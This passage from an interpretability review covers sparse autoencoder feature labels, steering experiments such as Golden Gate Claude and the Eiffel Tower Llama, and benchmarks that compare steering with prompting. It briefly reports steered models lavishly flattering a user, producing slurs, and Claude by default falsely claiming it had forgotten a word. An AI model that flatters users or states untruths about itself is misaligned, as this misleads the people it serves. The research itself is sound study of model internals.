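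The format of a question can also mislead someone labelling a feature. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features in two Gemma 3 models that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A feature could do this by tracking the letter A, for example, so they reordered the answers and changed the prompt format. They then ranked features by how strongly each depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording of the text. They excluded from their shortlist any feature in the top fifth on any measure.

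Of the features selected by HalluSAE, an earlier method adapted for comparison, 95.5% failed the criterion for such artefacts. If the four rankings were independent, 59% of all features (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail by landing in the top fifth on at least one of them. The HalluSAE features still look worse than that, but the criterion would also reject many ordinary features.

### Labels for a feature's effect on the output

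A label based on activating texts describes when a feature fires, but not what it does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed output-centred descriptions. Such a description can be based on the tokens y whose unembedding vectors γ(y) have the largest dot products with the feature's decoder direction d. The feature directly promotes these tokens, because adding d to the residual stream raises the score of y in proportion to d · γ(y), apart from the final normalisation and anything later layers do.

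In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use this calculation alone, without activating texts or a language model to write the label. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top ten tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "cold". A feature counts as "semantic" if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of features meet these criteria, though this share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose.

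In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the earliest layers pass this test, while more than half do in the last layer. Many of the early features do have a clear meaning on the input side, which Liu and Deng found by comparing the encoder's weights with the token embeddings. Other features may have no clear tokens on either side because they have a different function, such as changing which earlier tokens the next attention layer attends to. A label made from activating texts would probably miss that function.

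Liu and Deng checked the labels against the model's behaviour by setting semantic features to zero on the prompts that activated them most. They paired each one with a non-semantic feature of matched size that fired at the same position. Removing the semantic feature changed the associated token's score more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched ones. The effects would presumably be smaller on prompts where the features fire less strongly.

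A language model can also learn to label a feature from the direction itself. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream of a Gemma 3 model as the model reads a fixed request for an explanation. It fine-tunes the later layers on thousands of labelled features from the website Neuronpedia. The trained model can then label new features without processing a large body of text. Given two directions at once, it produces an explanation that combines both meanings.

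In the best set-up, a judge model found that the new explanations agreed with the Neuronpedia labels for 52.3 to 80.5% of features, depending on the test set. For the smallest model at its deepest tested layer, agreement never exceeded 11%. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement does not show that an explanation is correct, because the Neuronpedia labels come from texts that activate the features. The explaining model was also trained on labels of this kind, so it may have learned their typical mistakes.

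### Good scores from random networks

A label can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

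A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on the word "dog" and is correctly labelled "dog". To tell such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on a single token and 3 bits if it is divided equally among eight. The average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but tended to stay low in the random ones.

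Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average label score does not show that the features result from learning. They do not claim that SAEs fail on trained models. The scores of trained and random models overlapped less when the models were small. The random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

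Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model intact. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder weights instead. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

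The soft-frozen version almost matched full training on label scores (0.88 compared with 0.90). In one design it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training and about 60% for the two fully frozen versions. Another test measured whether editing features could change one fact without changing related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Full training scored 0.72 to 0.74, the soft-frozen version up to 0.78, a frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62, and a frozen encoder 0.63.

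The soft-frozen directions are less random than the term suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also trained, and it determines when a feature fires, which is what a label score tests. Label scores did fall when the encoder was frozen at random, which fixes the pattern of firing, and only about 30% of features then scored above 0.7.

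The classification results are harder to dismiss. Like the OpenAI team's yes-or-no tasks, this test measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept. SAEs with full training and those with a frozen decoder both scored 0.70, while those with a frozen encoder scored 0.65 and guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of features, one will usually match a concept fairly well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and recommend random versions as a standard baseline. Even a label score of 0.90 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random version would score.

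### When an edit works through the wrong route

Editing a feature tests what it can do to the output, but the method of editing matters. If a researcher replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction after changing one feature, the output may change because the unexplained part of the activation has gone missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the intended change:

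h' = h + (new strength − old strength) × d.

If the new and old strengths are equal, the activation stays exactly as it was.

Even with this precaution, a successful edit may not show how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed this for activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of an activation from one input to another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) and an output equal to h₂ + h₃. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The first coordinate differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output but is zero for both inputs. The model uses only the third to distinguish the inputs.

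Suppose a feature has the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its reading is √2 for A and 0 for B, so it distinguishes the two inputs perfectly. Copying A's reading into B gives

h'_B = (0, 0, 0) + √2 × v = (1, 1, 0).

The output for B rises from 0 to 1, exactly as for A, which makes the feature seem both to detect the input and to control the answer, even though the patch did not change the third coordinate. The patch used information from the first coordinate, which does not affect the model's output, and changed the output through the second, which the model does not normally use for these inputs.

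Patching the coordinates separately exposes the illusion. Copying only the first coordinate gives (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Copying the second changes nothing. Copying the third gives (0, 0, 1) and an output of 1.

Lamsiyah and colleagues' example shows that this fault is possible, not that all trained SAEs have it. The edit does change the answer, so such a feature could still be useful for controlling a model, but it would be the wrong one to cite when explaining why the unedited model answered as it did. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and overlook a part that the model does use. If two parts carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect.

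### Which test supports which claim

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for each claim that someone might make about a feature.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes when the feature fires | It fits selected activating texts | It predicts activity on new texts with and without the concept | It also passes hard negatives and separates the feature from similar ones |
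| The feature predicts an outcome | It correlates with the outcome in the training data | It predicts well on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | It works in other settings, the rival methods had the same labels, and the tests check for confounding |
| The feature has a role in the model's computation | It fires alongside the behaviour, or an edit without proper controls has an effect | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | The tests also control for reconstruction error, vary the meaning of the input and check other routes |
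| The feature can control the model on a task | A few selected examples work | It beats a baseline, and someone has measured the side effects | It beats equally well-chosen alternatives, and the tests cover robustness, side effects and persistence |

By these standards, the label "errors in code" has good support as a description of when the feature fires, because it passed several tests with hard negatives, though nobody measured its sensitivity. The evidence for the feature's role in the computation is moderate, because the edits had the predicted effects but did not rule out other routes. The evidence for such a role is weaker for the error-predicting features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected, so "predicts errors" would be a fair label for them but "causes errors" would not. Editing these features shifted the model's preference between answers more than editing randomly chosen active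 features did, but it rarely corrected a wrong answer, and the direction of the shift changed with the prompt format and answer order.

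## What did the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration do, and what does it show?

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers to almost any question. Anthropic's researchers had found a dictionary feature for the bridge and held its activation far above its natural range, whatever the user typed. Like the experiments with the code-error feature, the demonstration tested whether a label based on the texts that activate a feature also predicts the feature's effect on the output.

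### What the bridge feature responds to

Templeton and colleagues call the feature 34M/31164353 because it is number 31,164,353 in the largest of their three dictionaries, which has about 34 million entries. Nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. It also activates, more weakly, on other San Francisco landmarks, on similar bridges and on monuments elsewhere.

The feature also responds to mentions of the bridge in other languages. The researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In all six languages, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is a small test of sensitivity, and a rather easy one compared with a passing allusion to the bridge, because the first sentence of an encyclopedia article names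 its subject.

A picture of the bridge also activated this feature more strongly than any other feature, excluding those that fire on nearly any image. The next strongest were two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

The directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to the bridge direction, while those for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, lie much further away. Anthropic's summary of the paper lists other neighbours, including the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, Alfred Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco. Steering along the bridge direction therefore also steers partly along the directions of its neighbours.

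### Holding the feature at ten times its maximum

The edit takes place in the residual stream at the middle of the model, where the researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Write h for the activation at one token. The SAE splits it into

h = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, c is a constant and e is the reconstruction error. To clamp feature k, the researchers replace zₖ with a value of their choice, z'ₖ, and add everything up again. All the other terms are the same as before, so the result is

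h' = h + (z'ₖ − zₖ)dₖ.

In matrix form this is h' = h + D(z' − z), where the columns of D are the feature directions and z' differs from z only in entry k. Adding e back keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the output can't change because that part was lost.

The later layers then process h' as usual, and the model's weights stay the same. According to the paper's methods appendix, the researchers make this change for every input and at every token position, so it affects both the user's question and Claude's answer. Each token Claude writes also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a first mention of the bridge makes further mentions more likely.

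Templeton and colleagues express the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. For the bridge, they used 10 times that maximum. To illustrate how large this push might be with invented numbers, suppose a typical activation has length 100 and the bridge feature never exceeds 8 on natural text. On a token unrelated to bridges, zₖ is 0, so the clamp adds 80 units along the bridge direction. If that direction is perpendicular to the original activation, the new length is √(100² + 80²), or about 128.

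| Bridge feature held at | Length of the activation | Bridge direction's share of the squared length | Length of the original part after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (its maximum) | 100.3 | 0.6% | 99.7 |
| 80 (10 times) | 128 | 39% | 78 |
| 800 (100 times) | 806 | 98% | 12 |

The last column accounts for rescaling. Most transformers rescale the stream to a standard length, here 100, before each layer uses it, so a large push along one direction also weakens everything else. The original activation keeps about four fifths of its size at 10 times the maximum, which may be enough for the model to keep answering the question, but only an eighth at 100 times. This fits the researchers' observation that values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

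The push also affects features that the researchers did not select. If the Alcatraz direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the bridge direction (another invented number), adding 80 units along the bridge direction raises the reading along the Alcatraz direction by 32. The clamp does not change the SAE's own entry for Alcatraz, but the later layers take the stream as input, not the SAE's list of entries.

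Clamping a feature within its natural range usually had no interesting effect. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features are active together. A stronger clamp would then make up for the absence of the others. Whether or not they are right, the strong clamp puts the model into a state that ordinary text doesn't produce. The demonstration shows how the later layers respond to that state, which may differ from how they respond to a normal mention of the bridge.

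### What Claude wrote

When asked "what is your physical form?", Claude normally answers that it is an AI model and has no physical form. With the bridge feature clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself".

Later in the week that it released the paper, Anthropic put a public version of the model, called Golden Gate Claude, on its website for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

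Willison's blog post *Golden Gate Claude*, from the day the demonstration ended, records two more answers. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate", because of the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away any fog, pouring the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination" and letting it dry so that pedestrians could walk along it.

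Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, in contrast to adding an instruction to the prompt or retraining the model on new data. The edit was precise in that it changed one direction at one depth, but it also made the bridge dominate answers to unrelated requests, including the recipe, which nobody could follow. These examples are also anecdotes that people shared because they were funny, so they can't show how often the steering worked or how much it damaged other answers.

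The feature's label, "References to the Golden Gate Bridge", would lead us to expect Claude to mention the bridge more often, but not to claim to be the bridge. One possible explanation is that the clamp also applies to tokens that refer to Claude, such as "your" in the question about its physical form. Later layers would then receive a strong bridge signal at positions that normally carry information about an AI assistant. Researchers could test this by clamping the feature at only some positions.

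### Other features, other strengths

The team clamped many features besides the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The clamping strengths below come from the paper, and its preprint edition also gives the exact prompts and outputs for the programming examples.

| Feature | Held at | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal conflict | 2 times its maximum | Revealed a word that the user had asked it to forget |
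| Code error | 3 times | Made up an error message for a correct program |
| Addition | 5 times | Gave 3 as the result of a program that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 times | Mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 times | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

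The themes in Claude's responses change depending on which feature is amplified, so these cases act as a rough control for one another. If strongly amplifying any feature made Claude talk about bridges, holding the praise feature at 5 times its maximum would have done so too.

The internal-conflict case shows why a feature shouldn't be labelled just from its effect on the output. A transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input, but by default Claude said that it had. With the internal-conflict feature clamped, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer, so the change in output alone doesn't show which of the two features caused it.

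Templeton and colleagues also tried steering with simple probes, built from small sets of examples like the probes they had failed to interpret. They tested seven concepts and tuned the strength of each probe direction by hand. For gender bias and agreement, the probe steered about as well as the feature. For the other five, including secrecy and code errors, only the feature worked. The comparison is biased towards the features, because the team chose concepts for which clamping a feature had already worked.

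### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment on the same model. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce it on an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. He knew of no earlier public reproduction.

He searched Neuronpedia for features whose strongest examples were clearly about the Eiffel Tower, and found one in layer 15 of the model's 32. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77. Anthropic had used 5 to 10 times the maximum, which here would have meant a steering strength between about 24 and 48, but anything above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

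The best strength also varied with the question. At a strength of 8, Llama answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but the same strength had no obvious effect when it was asked for business ideas. At 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" broke down into repetition.

To choose a strength systematically, Louapre had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether it referred to the Eiffel Tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. He combined the grades a, b and c into their harmonic mean,

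3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

which counts as zero if any grade is zero. Fluent answers that never mention the tower therefore get no credit, and neither does gibberish that does mention it.

He first tried strengths from 0 to about 15 on 50 prompts. Below 5, Llama behaved almost as usual. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often but followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. At higher strengths, it stopped referring to the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, or 1.8 times the feature's maximum.

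That is a little over half the typical length of a layer 15 activation, which is about 15 units. Ten times the maximum would be about three times the typical length. Louapre could not explain why Claude tolerated such a high multiple. Claude 3 Sonnet may be more robust, but its bridge feature may also have a small maximum compared with the length of the model's activations. In the invented example, 10 times the maximum was only 0.8 of the length. The paper reports neither the model's size nor the strength of the push relative to the stream, so we can't compare the two models directly.

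Louapre then tested the steering strength of 8.5 on 400 new prompts. For comparison, he used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) to tell the unedited model to include a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 0.44 with steering and 1.67 with the system prompt. Because the lowest possible harmonic mean above zero is 1, at least 56% of the steered answers must have scored zero on at least one criterion.

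These results came from adding 8.5 units to the feature's existing strength. Clamping it at 8.5 instead made Llama refer to the tower more often without making the answers worse. One reason may be that a clamp prevents the strength from building up when the preceding text already mentions the tower. Louapre also suggests, but has not tested, that other features may suppress an overactive concept. This would explain answers that describe the model as the Eiffel Tower and then retract the description. Penalising repeated tokens and sampling less randomly made the answers more fluent.

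He expected a larger gain from steering several features at once. He had found 19 Eiffel Tower features in seven layers and selected eight from the middle layers. An automatic search for the best steering strengths improved the overall score only marginally, whether he used two features or all eight. The features may be redundant, so that one is enough to activate the concept, or the search may have missed a better combination because the scores were very noisy.

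The system prompt was clearly a better way than steering to get a chatbot that talks about the Eiffel Tower. But even clumsy steering gives useful evidence about the direction in layer 15, which the prompt does not. Louapre's experiment shows that the basic effect is not unique to Claude. It also shows how much work it can take to find a steering strength that produces the effect and keeps the answers readable.

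### From steering to explanation

Templeton and colleagues chose the label for the bridge feature by reading texts on which it was active. They then changed the feature on prompts where it was inactive, and the output changed in the way the label suggested. This is strong evidence that the feature's direction can cause Claude to write about the bridge. The reported answers keep returning to this bridge and not to Alcatraz or cable cars, so the narrow label also fits the output better than a broad one such as "San Francisco" would.

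In its summary of the paper, Anthropic went further and concluded that Claude probably uses these features to represent the world and produce its behaviour. The bridge experiment alone gives weaker support for that, because it only shows what happens when the feature is far above its natural strength. To find out what the feature does at its natural strength, researchers would have to set it to zero on ordinary texts about the bridge and measure which predictions get worse. The team ran this kind of test on the Kobe Bryant prompt.

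Claude's representation of the bridge may also involve more than one feature. The word "Bridge" in its name activates several others, and a feature for popular tourist attractions in the smallest dictionary also responds to the bridge. Some concepts have no feature of their own in any of the dictionaries. For example, Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The researchers point out that a model can represent something by a combination of features. "Large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would be enough to identify New York City.

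For the same reason, the demonstration gives little reason to think that deleting the feature would make Claude forget the bridge. Raising a feature can be enough to bring up a subject even if the model also represents it in other ways, but removing the feature erases the subject only if the model has no other way to represent it. In the invented example, setting the bridge feature to zero removes at most 8 units from an activation of length 100. The features for the phrase "Golden Gate" and for famous landmarks remain, as does whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In its summary, Anthropic mentions that these techniques might one day make it possible to remove dangerous subject matter entirely, but the researchers did not try to remove anything in the bridge demonstration.

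## How precisely does steering one feature or neuron control behaviour?

Ideally, steering a feature would change only the intended behaviour. The bridge demonstration included no measurements, so it could not show whether this happens. Five months later, Anthropic used standard multiple-choice tests to measure the effects of steering in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Other groups have since compared steering with simpler ways of getting the same result, such as telling the model what to do.

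### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. Esin Durmus and co-workers added each feature's direction to the residual stream at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the model at each strength. They measured general ability with MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects, and PubMedQA, which is about medical research. They used BBQ to measure nine kinds of social bias, and also asked the model for its opinions on abortion and immigration.

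At strengths between −5 and 5, Claude did about as well on the ability tests as it did without steering. Outside this range its accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes Claude sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers, although they tested only nine strengths and so could locate its edges only roughly.

Within the usable range, steering could greatly change the answers it was meant to change. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and steering with one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. Steering with a feature for political neutrality moved the share from 32% to 50%, an even split.

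The same features also changed answers on other subjects. Increasing the strength of a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while the immigration feature changed that share by only 3.9 points.

Some of these side effects may come from the training data rather than from faults in the features. People who oppose abortion often hold conservative views on immigration too, and a model trained on their writing would learn the connection. In the researchers' small preliminary comparison, written instructions were about as specific as steering on these two topics.

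Some broad effects were beneficial. At strength 5, a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age-bias score by 17%, without reducing Claude's accuracy on BBQ. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that steering may not yet be reliable for making targeted changes. It tested only 29 of millions of features and estimated each result from ten sampled answers per question, so it could have missed small side effects.

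Steering every input can also worsen responses to requests that don't need it. O'Brien and co-workers (2024), cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, found that amplifying refusal features on every input can impair unrelated abilities. Some newer systems therefore turn steering on or off for each input.

### Firing on a word and making the model write it

The mismatch between a feature's label and its effect arises partly because the encoder weights that make the feature fire are separate from the decoder direction that steering adds to the residual stream. Training also optimises that direction only to help reconstruct activations. The direction's effect on the answer depends on the model's later layers, which that training doesn't use.

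As an invented example, suppose Claude's answers about immigration depend on a direction for conservative opinions. A feature that fires on any discussion of immigration, whether for or against, might have a cosine of 0.05 with that direction, and the anti-abortion feature a cosine of 0.3. Pushing the activations 20 units along the immigration feature would then move them 1 unit along the conservative direction, while the same push along the anti-abortion feature would move them 6 units. The anti-abortion feature would therefore have more effect on Claude's answers about immigration, even though it concerns a different topic.

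A feature's label also doesn't show whether steering will increase or decrease a behaviour. Amplifying a feature for awareness of gender bias raised Claude's bias score rather than lowering it. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have given too much weight to gender.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured this mismatch for 6,800 features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 100 from each layer. For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. Its input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on tokens in this list. To get its output score, they amplified the feature strongly while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They then took the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated

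P = (1 − r/V) × p,

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. If steering makes a listed token the most likely next word with a probability of 0.8, for example, the score is about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though predicting the word after "primary". So the feature seems to record the current word for later layers to use. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

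Most features scored high on at most one of the two measures. Input scores were high in the first half of each model and output scores in the last third, while both were low in between. Features that scored fairly high on both could still steer the model in odd ways. For example, one whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

### Comparing steering with a written instruction

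Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with about a dozen other methods in *AxBench*, using the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tested two layers in each model and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the labels of Gemma Scope's dictionary features, so every concept came with a feature that was supposed to represent it. Methods that learn from examples got 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

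The first task was to detect the concept in new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense. The second was to bring the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded the answers on the three criteria from Louapre's Eiffel Tower test, and the researchers combined the grades in the same way. They tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that did best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

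| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A written instruction to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A trained edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
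| SAE | The dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | The dictionary feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | The weights of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2. By the same reasoning as for the Eiffel Tower answers, an average of 0.165 means at least five in six answers steered with the labelled feature scored zero on one of the criteria.

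Prompting had the highest average score. On Gemma 2 2B it was level with LoReFT, at about 0.7, but on 9B it scored 1.07 and led by about 0.3. Both models are instruction-tuned, which gives prompting an advantage. Difference in means has no such advantage and needs only two averages and a subtraction, but it still beat the SAE features at both tasks.

The last two rows of the table are the most useful for judging what we can learn from a feature's label. Choosing the dictionary feature that best detects a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer. How well a direction tracks a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether adding it will produce the concept.

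Stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, the concept appeared in more answers as steering strength increased, then in fewer, while in the later layers the concept grades mostly kept rising. Using a single strength for all features, or testing only one layer, would therefore have made the comparison misleading.

The SAE's poor result may be partly due to its feature labels. Wu and colleagues note that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the test uses a feature that doesn't represent the target concept. For Gemma 2 2B, the available SAEs were also trained on the base model, while the test used the instruction-tuned model.

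### Do better-chosen features close the gap?

Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with high output scores. They reported a two- to threefold improvement over the results in *AxBench*.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues with every feature | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
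| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of the improvement came before the researchers selected any features. At layer 31, repeating the experiment with every feature raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and selection then raised it by only about another fifth. At layer 20, selection nearly doubled the score. The researchers suggest that the increase in the repeated experiment came from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. If so, a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between methods in separate studies is weak evidence that one method is better.

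The comparison with other methods also seems biased towards the selected features, because their average apparently covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover every concept. Someone who wanted to steer towards a concept with no good output feature would have to use another method. But the filter itself works. When Arad and colleagues filtered features at random in a separate test, the results did not improve.

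Selecting features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour is common but less effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this approach on several tasks and found that the top-scoring features were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. One reason may be feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features and only some of them rank highly.

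Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. They labelled features with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of using automatic labels. They treated each feature as a classifier that picks out posts in which it fires on enough tokens, and looked for the tag it matched best. After removing rare tags and features with low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each site.

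For each match, they tried strengths from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions, using cross-validation to choose the strength on some instructions and score it on others. On several sites, the features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. The features did not match prompting, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

LoRA's score came from the original study, which used narrower and often stranger concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are easier, and prompting also scored higher with them than with Neuronpedia's labels. LoRA might have scored higher too if it had been trained on the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the 50 best matches per site, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts.

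Jørgensen and Hansen write that the original study used one strength for all features, and they count their separate tuning as an improvement. But in the original study, Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Separate tuning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference, though the new study did use more instructions to choose each value.

Selecting features by output score doesn't explain the result either, since removing that step made only a modest difference. The match between features and human tags is the more likely cause. Features picked by the tag method steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. This supports the explanation that poor labels held SAEs back, at least for broad topics that people often write about.

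Some successful answers were still strange. With an "alcohol" feature clamped, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. The judge gave this 1.5 out of 2, so an answer can score well even if users probably wouldn't want it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for testing labels than in products.

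The largest gap between an SAE and a simple direction comes from a different task, in which steering must make a model answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. Daniil Gurgurov and co-workers built *CLaS-Bench* (2026) to measure this because earlier benchmarks had tested steering only in English. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference in means scored 84.5 on Llama 3.1 8B when applied directly to the residual stream, and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. But the best settings used layer 20 for the direct method and layer 25 for the SAE, so the result favours the direct method as a whole and does not show that the SAE itself caused the loss.

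These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. All the SAE results on Gemma fall below the prompting results, and the studies differ on which of the weaker methods comes second. That ranking depends on how researchers choose features, the strength and layer they use, the concepts they test and the methods they compare against. At layer 31, the SAE features scored 0.140 in the original study, below the 0.158 for difference in means, but they scored 0.387 without any selection when the experiment was repeated. None of these studies has run the test that Lamsiyah and colleagues propose, which would compare several dictionaries and direct activation directions using the same labels and tuning budget, and vary the selection rule separately.

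### One feature at several strengths

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering that feature alone at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, steered several features together and compared the results with steering in random directions.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired most strongly on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked the model questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer. For scale, activations at this layer had an average length of about 1,577.

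| Amount added along the feature's direction | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the feature made disclaimers disappear, which should not have happened if the label described the feature's effect. At +500, the model instead generated descriptions of itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers soon became repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. So the evidence for a second coherent effect is weak in this model.

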